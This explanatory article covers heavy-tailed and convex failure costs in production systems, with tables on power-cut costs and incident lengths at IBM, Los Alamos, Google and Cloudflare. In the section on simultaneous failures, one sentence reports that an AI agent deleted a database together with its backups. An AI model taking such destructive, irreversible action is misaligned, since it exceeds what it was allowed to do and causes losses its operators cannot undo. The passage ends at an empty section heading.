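# Rare severe failures in production systems and the decision to deploy AI

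## What do heavy tails and nonlinear costs mean?

A production system is one in live use that customers or operations depend on, such as a payment network, a hospital's records database, or a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. All such systems sometimes fail. In many of them, most failures do little damage, and a few do more than all the rest together. Engineers, insurers and bank supervisors have long studied this pattern. It also matters when deciding whether to deploy an AI system, because the benefits may arrive every day while the largest loss may take years to appear.

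In an invented example of this pattern, an online payments company has ten incidents in a year. An incident is an unplanned event in which a working system fails and causes, or nearly causes, harm. The incidents' costs, in thousands of dollars, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 14, 33 and 920.

The severity of an incident is how much harm it does, measured here in dollars and in other records by hours of lost service or customers cut off. The median severity, the midpoint of the ordered list, is $6,000. The mean, the total divided by the number of incidents, is $100,000, though no incident cost close to that amount. The mean depends almost wholly on one incident, which accounts for 92% of the year's losses. The other nine have a mean of about $8,900. The median shows what an incident usually costs, but a company that has to pay for all ten needs the mean.

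### Three separate claims

People who discuss lists like this one often conflate three claims: the cost of a failure is convex in its size, severity is heavy-tailed, and a few incidents make up most of the total.

Convexity describes how the cost of a single failure depends on its size. A convex cost grows faster than the failure does, so doubling the failure more than doubles the cost. If an outage of s hours costs s² thousand dollars, one hour costs $1,000 and two hours cost $4,000. "Nonlinear cost" usually means this kind of cost. A heavy tail is a property of the distribution of severities across many incidents. The probability of exceeding a given severity falls more slowly than any exponential curve as severity rises, so one incident can be about as severe as all the others combined. Concentration is the share of the total cost that comes from the largest incidents.

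Convex costs, heavy tails and concentrated losses don't guarantee one another. Squared costs are convex, but if outages can't last longer than four hours, none can cost more than $16,000, so severity has no heavy tail. A company that pays $10 to every customer it cuts off has a linear cost, but its severities will still be heavy-tailed if the number of customers cut off is. If 99 incidents in 100 cost $1,000 and the other costs $1 million, the million-dollar incidents account for 91% of the expected total, although severity has only two possible values and so cannot have a heavy tail. The payments company's list shows only that its costs are concentrated. It doesn't give the incidents' sizes, so we can't tell whether costs are convex, and ten numbers are too few to determine the shape of a tail.

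If cost is a convex function of failure size, the average cost of failures is greater than the cost of a failure of average size, whatever the spread of sizes. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. Under the squared rule, outages of one and three hours cost $1,000 and $9,000, an average of $5,000, whereas an outage of the average length, two hours, costs $4,000. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) explains that the convex function stretches values above the median more than those below it, so a symmetric spread of sizes becomes a lopsided spread of costs with a higher mean. Anyone who budgets for a failure of average size will therefore budget too little, even without a heavy tail.

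### Exponential, lognormal and Pareto tails

"Heavy" is a relative word, and Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the point of comparison. For an exponential severity X with rate λ, the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = e^(−λx),

and the mean is 1/λ. Each further step of the same length cuts the chance by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive μ however small, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) grows without limit at large x. No exponential, however slow, can hold such a tail down.

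Nair and colleagues remark that five people from different fields may give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed", and that "fat-tailed", "long-tailed" and "power-law" are sometimes used as synonyms for it and sometimes mean something narrower. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses "fat tails" for any distribution with thicker tails than the bell curve, including the exponential itself.

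A severity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The spread of severities depends on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The mean exceeds the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), which is 1.6 at σ = 1, 7.4 at σ = 2 and 90 at σ = 3. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance are finite at every σ.

A Pareto severity, also called a power law, follows

P(X > x) = (x/x_m)^(−α) for x ≥ x_m,

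where x_m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, whether x is a thousand dollars or a billion, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, proves that no other distribution has this indifference to scale. Real data seldom follow the formula all the way down. More often they follow it only above some threshold, and in that case the distribution has a Pareto tail. One trap awaits readers who compare figures across papers: Newman's exponent describes the density of the distribution and is the tail index plus 1, so his 2.5 is a tail index of 1.5.

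The table compares three severities that all have the same mean.

| Severity | Chance of exceeding 10 times the mean | 20 times the mean | 100 times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | less than 1 in 10^43 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 in 395 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 6 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 40,000 |

At ten times the mean, the lognormal and the Pareto are practically the same, and it would be hard to tell them apart there from a record of a few hundred incidents. At a hundred times the mean, they differ by a factor of 150, so the choice of curve can determine the estimated chance of an incident far larger than any on record. Taleb argues that disputes over which of the two fits a dataset matter little in practice, because a wide lognormal soon behaves like a power law. His argument is fair for wide lognormals and for the stability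 of averages, which is what he measures, but it does not carry over to the chance of such an extreme incident.

The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states that the mean of X^n is infinite exactly when α ≤ n. At α ≤ 2 the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from data doesn't converge to a fixed value as the sample grows. At α ≤ 1 the mean is also infinite. Above 1 the mean is αx_m/(α − 1), where x_m is the minimum. That is twice the minimum at α = 2, about seven times at α = 1.16 and 21 times at α = 1.05.

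Newman points out that when a distribution has an infinite mean, any finite set of measurements still has a finite average, but the average from one sample is no guide to the average from the next. The largest of n incidents is roughly the size that any one incident has a 1 in n chance of exceeding, which is x_m × n^(1/α). At α = 0.75, the largest of a thousand incidents is around 10,000 times the minimum, and alone adds ten times the minimum to the average. The largest of a million incidents adds a hundred times the minimum. The average therefore keeps rising as the record gets longer.

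The world's wealth is finite, so no real loss can follow an infinite-mean curve indefinitely. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because these models fit many loss records better. Published estimates of α are at or below 1 for several kinds of catastrophic and operational loss. An analyst can always force a finite mean by cutting the curve off at some maximum, but the answer then depends on the maximum chosen, and Chen and Wang warn that it may mislead. A severity cap, which is a technical or contractual limit on how much harm one incident can do, replaces that arbitrary maximum with a real one. If there is no cap and α is at or below 1, nobody can know the expected loss without knowing the worst possible loss.

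### The share of the largest incidents

For α > 1 the share of the total that falls to the largest incidents has a simple formula. Let x_p be the severity that a fraction p of incidents exceed. Setting (x_p/x_m)^(−α) equal to p gives x_p = x_m × p^(−1/α). The incidents above any level x hold a share (x/x_m)^(1−α) of the expected total, which follows from integrating severity over the tail and dividing by the mean. Putting x_p in place of x gives

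share of the top fraction p = p^(1−1/α).

Newman derives the same result for wealth, in different notation. At α = 1.16 the exponent is 0.138, so the top 20% of incidents hold about 80% of the total (the 80/20 rule) and the top 1% hold about 53%. At α = 2 the exponent is 0.5 and the top 1% hold 10%. The formula fails at α ≤ 1 because the expected total is infinite. In that case, the share held by any top fraction approaches 100% as the sample grows.

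| Severity | Top 20% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.01% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |

In the exponential row, the top fifth of incidents account for more of the total than they do under a Pareto with α = 2, even though only the Pareto is heavy-tailed. A statement like "a fifth of our incidents cause half of our losses" is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail. A heavy tail shows up among the largest incidents, the top hundredth and beyond, and most records contain only a few of those.

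### From convex cost to a heavy tail

Although convexity and heavy tails are separate claims, a convex cost can produce a heavy tail out of failures whose sizes look quite ordinary. Let the size S of a failure be exponential with rate λ, and let its cost be C = e^(kS), so that each additional unit of size multiplies the cost by the same factor. The cost exceeds c exactly when the size exceeds (ln c)/k. Hence

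P(C > c) = P(S > (ln c)/k) = e^(−(λ/k) ln c) = c^(−λ/k).

This is a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index α = λ/k. Newman gives the general derivation and describes how Reed and Hughes applied it to populations that grow exponentially and die out at random times. The sizes of these populations when they die out follow a power law.

A spreading fault works the same way. Suppose that corrupted data spread from one database to the next, that the damage doubles every 20 minutes, and that engineers stop the spread after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 25 minutes. Then k is (ln 2)/20, or 0.035 per minute, λ is 0.04 per minute, and α is about 1.15, close to the 80/20 case. If the mean time to stop the spread rises to 30 minutes, α falls to 0.96 and the mean cost becomes infinite, because the damage grows faster with time than the chance of an incident lasting that long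 declines. The durations would not alert the engineers to this change, since in both cases fewer than one incident in a hundred lasts more than five times the average.

If sizes already have a Pareto tail, a much milder convexity is enough. Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, gives a one-line proof. If P(S > s) is proportional to s^(−α), then P(S^p > c) = P(S > c^(1/p)), which is proportional to c^(−α/p), so the p-th power of the size has tail index α/p. For example, if cost is the square of size and size has a tail index of 1.5, cost has a tail index of 0.75. The mean size is then three times the minimum, but the mean cost is infinite.

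The tail of the costs depends on both the distribution of sizes and the steepness of the cost curve, and only some combinations produce a Pareto tail. If size is normally distributed, an exponential cost curve gives lognormal costs, and a squared one gives costs that are not heavy-tailed. If size is exponentially distributed, a squared cost exceeds c with probability e^(−λ√c), so the distribution of costs is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean and variance. An observer who knows only that cost is convex cannot tell which of these cases applies.

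The cost curve may also stop being convex. *Where Do Thin Tails Come From?* (2013) describes an S-shaped response in which harm accelerates, slows and then levels off, because something already destroyed, such as a burnt warehouse, cannot be damaged further. If the curve flattens at a known level, severity has a known maximum and a finite mean. The derivations above then describe losses only up to that maximum, but they extend to much larger losses when damage can spread beyond the system that failed.

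### What past losses say about future ones

When losses have a heavy tail, the average loss so far is a poor guide for an operator who does not know how bad a system's worst failure can be. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that rare events determine the mean, and that it takes a great deal of data to observe them. In an 80/20 distribution, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. A short record usually contains none of the incidents that matter most, so its average is too low. If the year had ended before the tenth incident, the payments company would have put its average loss at $8,900.

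Taleb calculates how much data is enough by measuring how fast the typical error of an average shrinks as observations accumulate, with the bell curve as the benchmark. Matching the stability of an average over 30 bell-curve observations takes 543 observations of a Pareto variable with α = 3, even though its variance is finite. At α of about 1.14, the 80/20 case, he puts the requirement at more than a billion additional observations, which is more incidents than any operator will ever log.

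*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it. This works better because α carries some information about losses that have not happened yet. But when α is near 1, a small error in α can change the mean greatly. For example, the error formula in Newman gives a standard error of 0.12 for an estimate of 1.2 from 100 incidents in the tail. Within one standard error of that estimate, the mean ranges from about 4 to 13.5 times the minimum, and at two standard errors below it, the mean is infinite.

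The worst loss on record is also an unsafe guide. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes a builder who sets the height of a levee by the highest past flood, and so gives every higher flood a probability of zero, even though that flood was itself higher than any before it. If incidents are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of costing more than each of the first ten, whatever the distribution. But the distribution does affect how far a new record exceeds the old one. If severities are exponential, the new record exceeds the old one by the mean severity, on average. If they follow a Pareto distribution with index α, the new record is on average α/(α − 1) times the old one. For the payments company, with a record of $920,000 and an index of 1.16, the next record would average about $6.7 million.

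## Does the cost of a failure grow faster than its size?

The previous section assumed squared and exponential cost rules. Whether real failures follow similar rules depends on whether we measure size by how long the failure lasts, how many people or records it reaches, or how many things fail together.

If the cost of a failure is convex in its size, each additional unit of size costs more than the one before. The average cost per unit is a less reliable sign of convexity because many failures have a fixed cost, such as the work of restarting a factory. A longer outage spreads that fixed cost over more hours, so the average cost per hour can fall even when every extra hour costs the same.

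### Longer outages

The best measurements come from power cuts. A customer damage function is an equation that predicts what a power cut costs a customer from its length, its timing and the kind of customer. Utilities use these functions to judge whether a sturdier line or a faster repair is worth its price. *Reliability as a Design Principle* (2026), a review of research on small local grids, explains that the functions allow for costs that rise faster than the length of the outage. A large recent survey found mostly the opposite, with costs rising more slowly than outage length.

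*ICE Calculator 2*, a 2026 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), uses about 5,300 usable responses from US businesses and other organisations and 4,200 from households. Researchers asked the organisations what power cuts of four lengths would cost them. They used the answers to estimate the chance that a cut costs a customer anything, and the cost if it does. The expected cost in the table is the product of these two estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from it by division.

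| Length of power cut | Cost to an average business | Cost per hour | Cost of each hour added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $548 | $6,600 | |
| 2 hours | $3,571 | $1,790 | $1,580 |
| 8 hours | $7,708 | $960 | $690 |
| 24 hours | $13,878 | $580 | $390 |

Both hourly columns show the cost per hour falling as a power cut gets longer, so over the first day the total cost is concave, meaning it grows more slowly than the cut's length. One eight-hour cut costs the average business $7,708, while four separate two-hour cuts cost it $14,284. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), which plans rolling blackouts, also assumes that industrial districts often prefer a few long cuts to many short ones, but it gives its example residential district the opposite preference.

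Households do look different in the raw survey answers, where the cost of each extra hour rises and then falls. Researchers asked them what they would pay to avoid a power cut, and the average answers imply about $2.80 an hour for the first two hours, $4.00 an hour for the next six, and $1.40 an hour after that. The report's fitted household curve smooths out this rise and fall, and at both two and eight hours it misses the survey average by more than the 90% margin of error. Spoiling food and flat phone batteries would explain the higher hourly cost between two and eight hours, although the answers do not show the cause.

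An older version of the same calculator also produces a curve that bends more than once. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) fitted a cubic function to the calculator's output and found that another hour without power typically costs more after eight hours than after sixteen.

An average over thousands of customers can rise smoothly even when the cost to each one rises in sharp steps. In the Berkeley Lab survey, 48% of organisations expected a power cut of a few minutes to cost them nothing, but only 8% expected that of a 24-hour cut. For many of them, the cost therefore starts partway through the 24 hours, at a point that differs between firms. A cold store loses little until its stock thaws, and a clinic until its batteries run out. A payments firm that recovers before the day's settlement deadline sends its payments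 late, but if it recovers an hour after the deadline, it has defaulted on them. To find such a step, a manager has to study a single site. *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage*, from the US national energy laboratory NREL, describes a free tool for doing this.

The survey covers local power cuts of up to a day. For longer and wider ones, Berkeley Lab researchers combined surveys with a model of the regional economy around Chicago. They estimated that a one-day cut would reduce output by $1.8 billion, a three-day cut by $3.7 billion and a 14-day cut by $15.2 billion. The first day costs the most and each later day adds about $1 billion, so the cost grows roughly in line with the length of the cut. Koichiro Ito, who co-wrote a study of Chile's 2025 blackout, told the University of Chicago that some of the activity lost on the day could shift to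 the following days.

Puerto Rico is the clearest case of a rising daily cost. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* puts the direct cost to customers of an island-wide outage at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30. Each day from the second to the fourteenth therefore adds an average of about $0.3 billion, and each day from the fifteenth to the thirtieth adds $1.5 billion. These figures exclude repairs, knock-on losses and deaths, so the true costs are higher. They are consistent with the Chicago estimates, which stop at two weeks, when Puerto Rico's costs begin to accelerate.

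Evidence on computing downtime is much weaker. People often quote a cost per minute, which the Ponemon Institute's 2016 survey of data-centre outages put at about $9,000. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, warn that this figure may be skewed towards more extreme events. It is also an average over whole outages, so it cannot show whether later minutes cost more than earlier ones. Their model of cloud outages charges each customer a fixed sum plus a constant hourly rate. For a small public body, the fixed sum is 20 units and the rate is about 2.2 units an hour, so a one-hour outage costs 22 units and a ten-hour outage costs 42. The cost per hour falls by four-fifths, but this follows from the model's assumption that costs rise linearly after the fixed sum.

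Few firms have the financial records that could settle this question. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, writes in Data Center Dynamics that organisations often fail to collect full financial data on their outages, and that some costs take months to emerge. An outage's length alone may also predict little about its cost. Five of the 11 outages from 2016 to 2018 that the institute rated most severe hit airlines, which lose money as soon as flights stop.

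### More people, more records

Researchers who price power cuts usually assume that cost is proportional to the number of customers affected. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) multiplies the customer-hours lost in each event by a flat $370.20, and its published version finds that blackout costs have a heavy tail even at that flat price. The customer time lost is itself heavy-tailed. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured the customer-minutes lost per event at five US utilities and found tail indices between 0.71 and 1.44, with three below 1. At those three, even a cost proportional to customer-minutes lost has an infinite mean if the Pareto tail continues without limit.

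It is still unknown whether a wider outage costs each customer more, because the Berkeley Lab survey had no questions about how wide an outage was. *ICE Calculator 2* notes that a wide, long outage also affects many people who still have power, harming some and benefiting others. A factory may lose its supplier, while a restaurant may gain customers from restaurants that have lost power.

For data breaches, there is evidence that cost does not grow faster than size. Analysts often estimate a breach's cost by multiplying the number of records exposed by an average cost per record. In *Exaggeration per record*, cyber-risk researchers at Cyentia tested this method on about 15 years of incidents, keeping only breaches of the sizes the average was meant for. They estimated about a 74% chance that an estimate is off by at least its own amount, and about a 37% chance that it is off by a factor of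 ten or more.

Cyentia's chart of cost per record against the number of records shows that the cost per record tends to fall as breaches grow, so the total cost tends to grow more slowly than the number of records. Error rates like these don't establish that on their own, because a wide scatter of costs at every size would produce them too. Fixed costs are a likely reason for the fall. If an investigation and its lawyers cost $500,000 and each record adds $1, a breach of 10,000 records costs $51 a record and a breach of 10 million costs $1.05. The larger breach still costs about 20 times as much in total and can account for most of a firm's losses.

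### Several failures at once

The case that cost grows faster than size is strongest when size means the number of things that fail together, because an operator's reserves are finite. Suppose a utility has ten repair crews and each fault takes one crew two hours to fix. If ten lines fail, each is out for two hours, for a total of 20 hours. If 20 lines fail, half of them have to wait two hours for a crew, and the total rises to 60 hours. If 40 fail, it is 200 hours. Each doubling in the number of failures at least triples the total outage time, even though each fault still takes two hours to fix.

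A queue for crews makes the cost rise more steeply as a failure grows, but running out of other reserves makes it jump. A company with three copies of a database can lose two of them and pay only for replacements, but if it also loses the third, it loses the data. An AI agent crossed this kind of threshold when it deleted a database along with its backups. Running out of cash can have the same effect. The payments company in the earlier example had one incident that cost $920,000. If it holds $1 million in cash, it survives that incident, but a loss 10% larger would exceed its cash by $12,000. It would then be unable to pay its customers and might lose the whole business.

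A cost that jumps at a threshold can then level off, whereas a convex curve keeps getting steeper. The cost levels off once the data are gone or the company has failed, as in the S-shaped response of the previous section. This may reconcile the power-cut figures with the idea of thresholds. A production line without backup power crosses its threshold in the first second, when the machines stop. The survey then measures its costs past that threshold, where each additional hour adds less than the one before.

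### Fragility as a convex response

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call a thing fragile if its expected losses beyond some chosen level are sensitive to the spread of outcomes on the bad side. When the losses come from an outside stress, such as an earthquake shaking a house, they prove that this sensitivity is equivalent to harm accelerating as the stress increases. They call the harm curve concave because they plot harm as a negative number, but it is convex when harm is plotted as a positive number.

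For a stress z and any n greater than 1, the condition is that H(nz) > n × H(z), where H is the harm, up to the point at which the thing breaks. If harm is the square of stress, then:

- ten shocks of size 1 do 10 × 1² = 10 units of harm;
- one shock of size 10 does 1 × 10² = 100 units.

They argue that such curves must be common because anything that has survived has already been through many small shocks. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If each did damage in proportion to its size, the accumulated harm would already have destroyed every house. Anything still standing must therefore suffer less than proportional damage from small shocks.

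This argument is convincing for cups and houses, which small shocks leave undamaged, but weaker for an operator's costs. A company pays for each small incident and can keep paying for years without collapsing, so its survival does not prove that its costs are convex. The business figures in the Berkeley Lab survey contradict the inequality, since four short power cuts cost more than one long cut of the same total length.

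The theory also gives engineers a way to test whether harm accelerates as stress increases. They can vary the stress a little and compare the harm, without knowing how likely each level of stress is. For example, suppose a system loses two orders at normal load, none at 10% less and 14 at 10% more. The average of the outer results is seven, well above two, so the harm is accelerating. The test works for smooth curves and for thresholds inside the range tested, but if the system fails completely at 30% above normal load, a test at 10% may not reveal it. Taleb and Douady recognise that harm may not vary smoothly near a threshold and define a version of their measure for larger steps, but someone still has to choose steps large enough to reach the threshold.

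### The rising price of reliability

Engineers often make a matching claim about prevention, that each further "nine" of reliability costs more than the last. A service that works 99.9% of the time has three nines. One form of this claim follows from arithmetic. Two nines allow 87.6 hours of downtime a year, three allow 8.8 hours and four allow 53 minutes, so the third nine saves 79 hours and the fourth saves eight. Even if both nines cost the same, each hour avoided costs ten times as much with the fourth.

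The stronger claim, that each extra nine of availability costs more than the last, does not always hold. If one server is down 1% of the time, two that fail independently are both down 0.01% of the time, and three are all down 0.0001% of the time. Each extra server costs the same and adds two nines. The cost per nine rises when the servers share a cause of failure, such as a faulty update that reaches all of them. If shared causes stop the whole group 0.05% of the time, adding servers cannot raise availability above 99.95%, and the operator has to pay for a harder fix, such as separately written software.

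Few measurements exist of what each additional nine of reliability costs, and the claim rests mostly on reasoning of this kind. *Reliability as a Design Principle* describes the standard rule, which is to keep spending until the next improvement costs as much as the interruptions it prevents. Applying that rule requires a cost curve, which the rule doesn't supply. *Quantifying Distribution System Resilience From Utility Data* estimates the benefits of improvements by rerunning one utility's outage history as if they had been in place. Repairs that were 10% faster would have made a very costly event 6% to 7% less likely, while lines 10% more resistant to wind would have made it only 2% less likely. Deciding which improvement is the better purchase would also require the price of each.

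People also adapt to the reliability they are used to. In *The valley of medium reliability*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook argues that the most dangerous systems are those just reliable enough for people to stop preparing for failure. Households keep candles because the power fails often enough, and hospitals have generators because failure would be disastrous. The danger lies between these cases, as when a family buys no insurance for land that could flood but hasn't yet. Cook expects the same of AI, because people rely on a fairly good system but not on a clumsy one, and the better system's rarer failures are also stranger.

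Cook offers examples but no data, and the Berkeley Lab survey gives his argument mixed support. Households with a backup generator valued avoiding a 24-hour cut at $43, against $58 for those without, so preparation does lower the cost. But households that had lost power in the past year valued it at $57, against $46 for the rest. If recent failures had made people better prepared, their figure should have been lower. *ICE Calculator 2* suggests that the experience may have been fresh in their minds, or that they may have had less patience for another cut.

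### Why thresholds matter more than curves

On this evidence, once simultaneous failures exceed the reserves, each additional failure adds more cost than the last, at least until everything is lost. During the first day of a power cut, each extra hour mostly adds less cost than the one before. Cost then rises roughly linearly over the following days, and more steeply in very long outages if Puerto Rico is typical. In data breaches, the cost per record falls as the breach gets larger. No single curve fits all of these, and the choice of curve may hardly matter for an operator with a hard limit.

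Suppose a company's outages have exponentially distributed lengths with a mean of one hour, and each hour costs $1,000. Its batteries last four hours, and it loses $1 million if they run out. About one outage in 55 lasts that long, so the four-hour threshold adds $18,300 to the expected cost of an outage, while the hourly charge adds $1,000. Replacing the hourly charge with the previous section's squared rule, which is strongly convex, raises the total by only $1,000. If the average outage lengthens to an hour and a half, the expected cost from the threshold rises to $69,500.

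The company could instead buy batteries that last eight hours. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, this cuts the expected loss at the threshold from $18,300 to $335. If they have the same average but follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the expected loss falls only from $24,100 to $8,500. The value of a larger reserve therefore depends on how outage lengths are distributed.

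## How are the length and impact of computing outages distributed?

Records from many operators show that most computing outages end within hours and a few last for days or weeks. There is much less evidence that the longest outages do the most harm, because operators usually publish only an outage's start time, its end time and their own rating of its severity.

### How long outages last

The best evidence for a Pareto tail comes from the early 2000s. Kato and Osogami (2006), in *Evaluating Availability under Heavy-tailed Repair Time*, analysed repairs on an in-house system at IBM and on a cluster of 1,024 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For the IBM system, they kept only incidents that affected service, because harmless ones can stay open longer than expected. They also read every description and removed faulty records.

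| | IBM system | Los Alamos cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 332 | 3,997 |
| Period | April 2005 to February 2006 | May 2002 to September 2005 |
| Median repair time | 49 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Mean repair time | 505 minutes | 179 minutes |
| Longest repair | 24.6 days | 17.6 days |
| Longest repair as a share of all repair time | 21% | 3.5% |
| Tail index, first estimate | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Tail index, second estimate | 1.03 | 1.24 |

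Kato and Osogami estimated the tail index in two ways. They first fitted a straight line to the tail on logarithmic axes, then fitted a Pareto-type curve to the 121 IBM incidents over 100 minutes and the 666 Los Alamos incidents over 200 minutes. The second method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.63 for IBM, which is too wide to show whether the mean repair time is finite. For Los Alamos the interval is 1.05 to 1.50, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance if the curve continues without limit.

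On both systems, however, the curve stops fitting the longest repairs, those above about 1,000 minutes. Kato and Osogami also cite Schroeder and Gibson's earlier finding that a lognormal distribution fit repair times at Los Alamos well. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Schroeder and Gibson fitted the whole distribution and Kato and Osogami fitted only the upper part.

Kato and Osogami proposed replacing the average with a return value, the repair time that a system exceeds on average once in a given period. They calculated it using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The one-year value for the IBM system is about 22 days, but its 95% interval runs from below zero to 49 days. In 11 months, one incident exceeded the estimate, close to the expected 0.9. This is weak support for the method because they checked the estimate against the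 same incidents they had used to calculate it.

More recent records come from online services. Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, studied incidents at three unnamed companies. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the sample sizes as 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, of which 173, 103 and 609 happened in 2019. At the second, Company B, half of the incidents lasted no more than 67 minutes and 5% lasted more than 528 minutes. The lengths looked roughly lognormal, but Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, points out that Davidovič did not test whether another distribution fitted better.

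The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) is a public collection of software incident reports. Its first annual report, in 2021, covered more than 1,800 incidents at close to 600 organisations, and operators had resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*. The 2022 report found that incident lengths looked lognormal at some organisations but not at others.

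A single incident can make up most of the downtime in a small sample. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, studied the 258 of 979 public Google incident reports that discussed a root cause. When the incidents were grouped by cause, the groups' median lengths ranged from 3.4 to 5.8 hours and their mean lengths from 13.5 to 69.8 hours. Bunschoten also grouped the incidents by how quickly engineers noticed the fault. Among faults that had gone unnoticed for some time, leaving out one incident of 1,063 hours cut the mean from 24.5 hours to 11.7, so that incident must have made up just over half of the group's total hours.

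In *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein charted the lengths of 591 incidents from 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Several lay far above the upper limit of the control chart, a tool factories use to separate ordinary variation from exceptional events. The chart does not show which distribution the lengths follow, since even an unchanging lognormal with Company B's spread would put about nine of 591 incidents more than three standard deviations above the mean.

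Hochstein's filters also affect the tail. He left out maintenance, incidents that Cloudflare had labelled as having no impact, and incidents whose length he could not extract automatically. He also dropped all billing problems after noticing that the four longest incidents in the full history, of 22 to 223 days, were about billing. That is sensible for studying lost service, but it removes the most extreme values before the analysis.

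*Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services*, a 2025 study by Google researchers, fitted 55 standard distributions to the number of outages per day, week or month, using three years of data from services with billions of users. The beta and the wrapped Cauchy fitted best, and both have a fixed maximum, so neither has a heavy tail. This result has no bearing on how the length or harm of outages is distributed, because a count ranks a day with twenty brief faults above a day with one ruinous outage.

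### Why average length is a poor guide

Operators often reduce their incident lengths to one number, the mean time to resolve (MTTR), which is the average length of a set of incidents. If it falls after they buy a tool or change a process, they may credit the change. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used a simulation to test whether that inference is safe. ("SRE" is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, explains the procedure:

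1. Split a company's real incidents into two groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that always works.
3. Calculate the MTTR of each group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the difference comes out near 10%.

The results varied so much that MTTR could not reliably show the improvement. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports a rerun on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of runs, the group with shortened incidents had the longer average. In others, the improvement looked much larger than it was. Only one company, which had thousands of incidents, got nearly reliable results, and even those were sometimes wrong.

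If Company B shortened its incidents by 10%, the average over 100 incidents would still be longer than the average over 100 earlier ones about 35% of the time. Benninghoff approximates the company's incident lengths with a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation, σ, of 1.25. The lengths then have a standard deviation of 1.94 times their mean, so an average over 100 incidents has a standard error of 19% of the mean. The difference between two such averages, one of them shortened by 10%, has a standard error of 26% of the original mean. Reducing the 35% to 5% would take about 1,850 incidents in each group, and Company B had 103 in 2019.

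MTTR also changes when nothing has improved. When Davidovič ran the simulation without shortening any incidents, the average still appeared much shorter or much longer in many runs. The median and the 95th percentile worked no better. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the lengths and converts the result back, barely worked with 500 or more incidents.

Benninghoff argues that operators should keep measuring how long incidents last but expect to detect only large changes. In his own simulation, he compared the geometric mean lengths of two groups of incidents and counted an improvement as detected only if it was statistically significant. With 100 incidents in each group, he detected a 50% improvement 97% of the time but a 10% improvement only about 9% of the time. With 4,000 in each group, he detected the 10% improvement 96% of the time, but a company with 100 incidents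 a year would need 80 years to collect enough for both groups.

These results depend on incident lengths being lognormal, which Benninghoff built into the simulation. The geometric mean is also insensitive to the longest incidents, which contribute the most downtime. With σ at 1.25, the longest 1% of incidents account for 14% of all downtime. Halving the length of those incidents would reduce total downtime by 7% but the geometric mean by only 0.7%.

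A Pareto tail makes the average even less stable. In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, Hochstein simulated outage lengths from a discrete power law with a true mean of 15 minutes and a tail index of about 1.04, close to the second estimate for the IBM system. In this distribution, 62% of outages last one minute. Hochstein drew 25 outages for each month and plotted the monthly MTTR.

The MTTR was below 5 minutes for the first two months. It rose to about 12 in the third month, fell below 5 again by the eighth, stayed at or under 5 through the eleventh, then jumped in the twelfth. A manager reading the chart would see a setback, five months of steady progress and then a disaster, although every outage came from the same distribution. The average was below the true mean of 15 minutes in each of the first eleven months. If outage lengths had followed a thin-tailed Poisson distribution with the same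 mean, nearly every monthly average would have been within two minutes of 15. Hochstein believes that real outage lengths follow a power law, but says that this exercise with made-up data is no evidence for it.

### The outages that users experience

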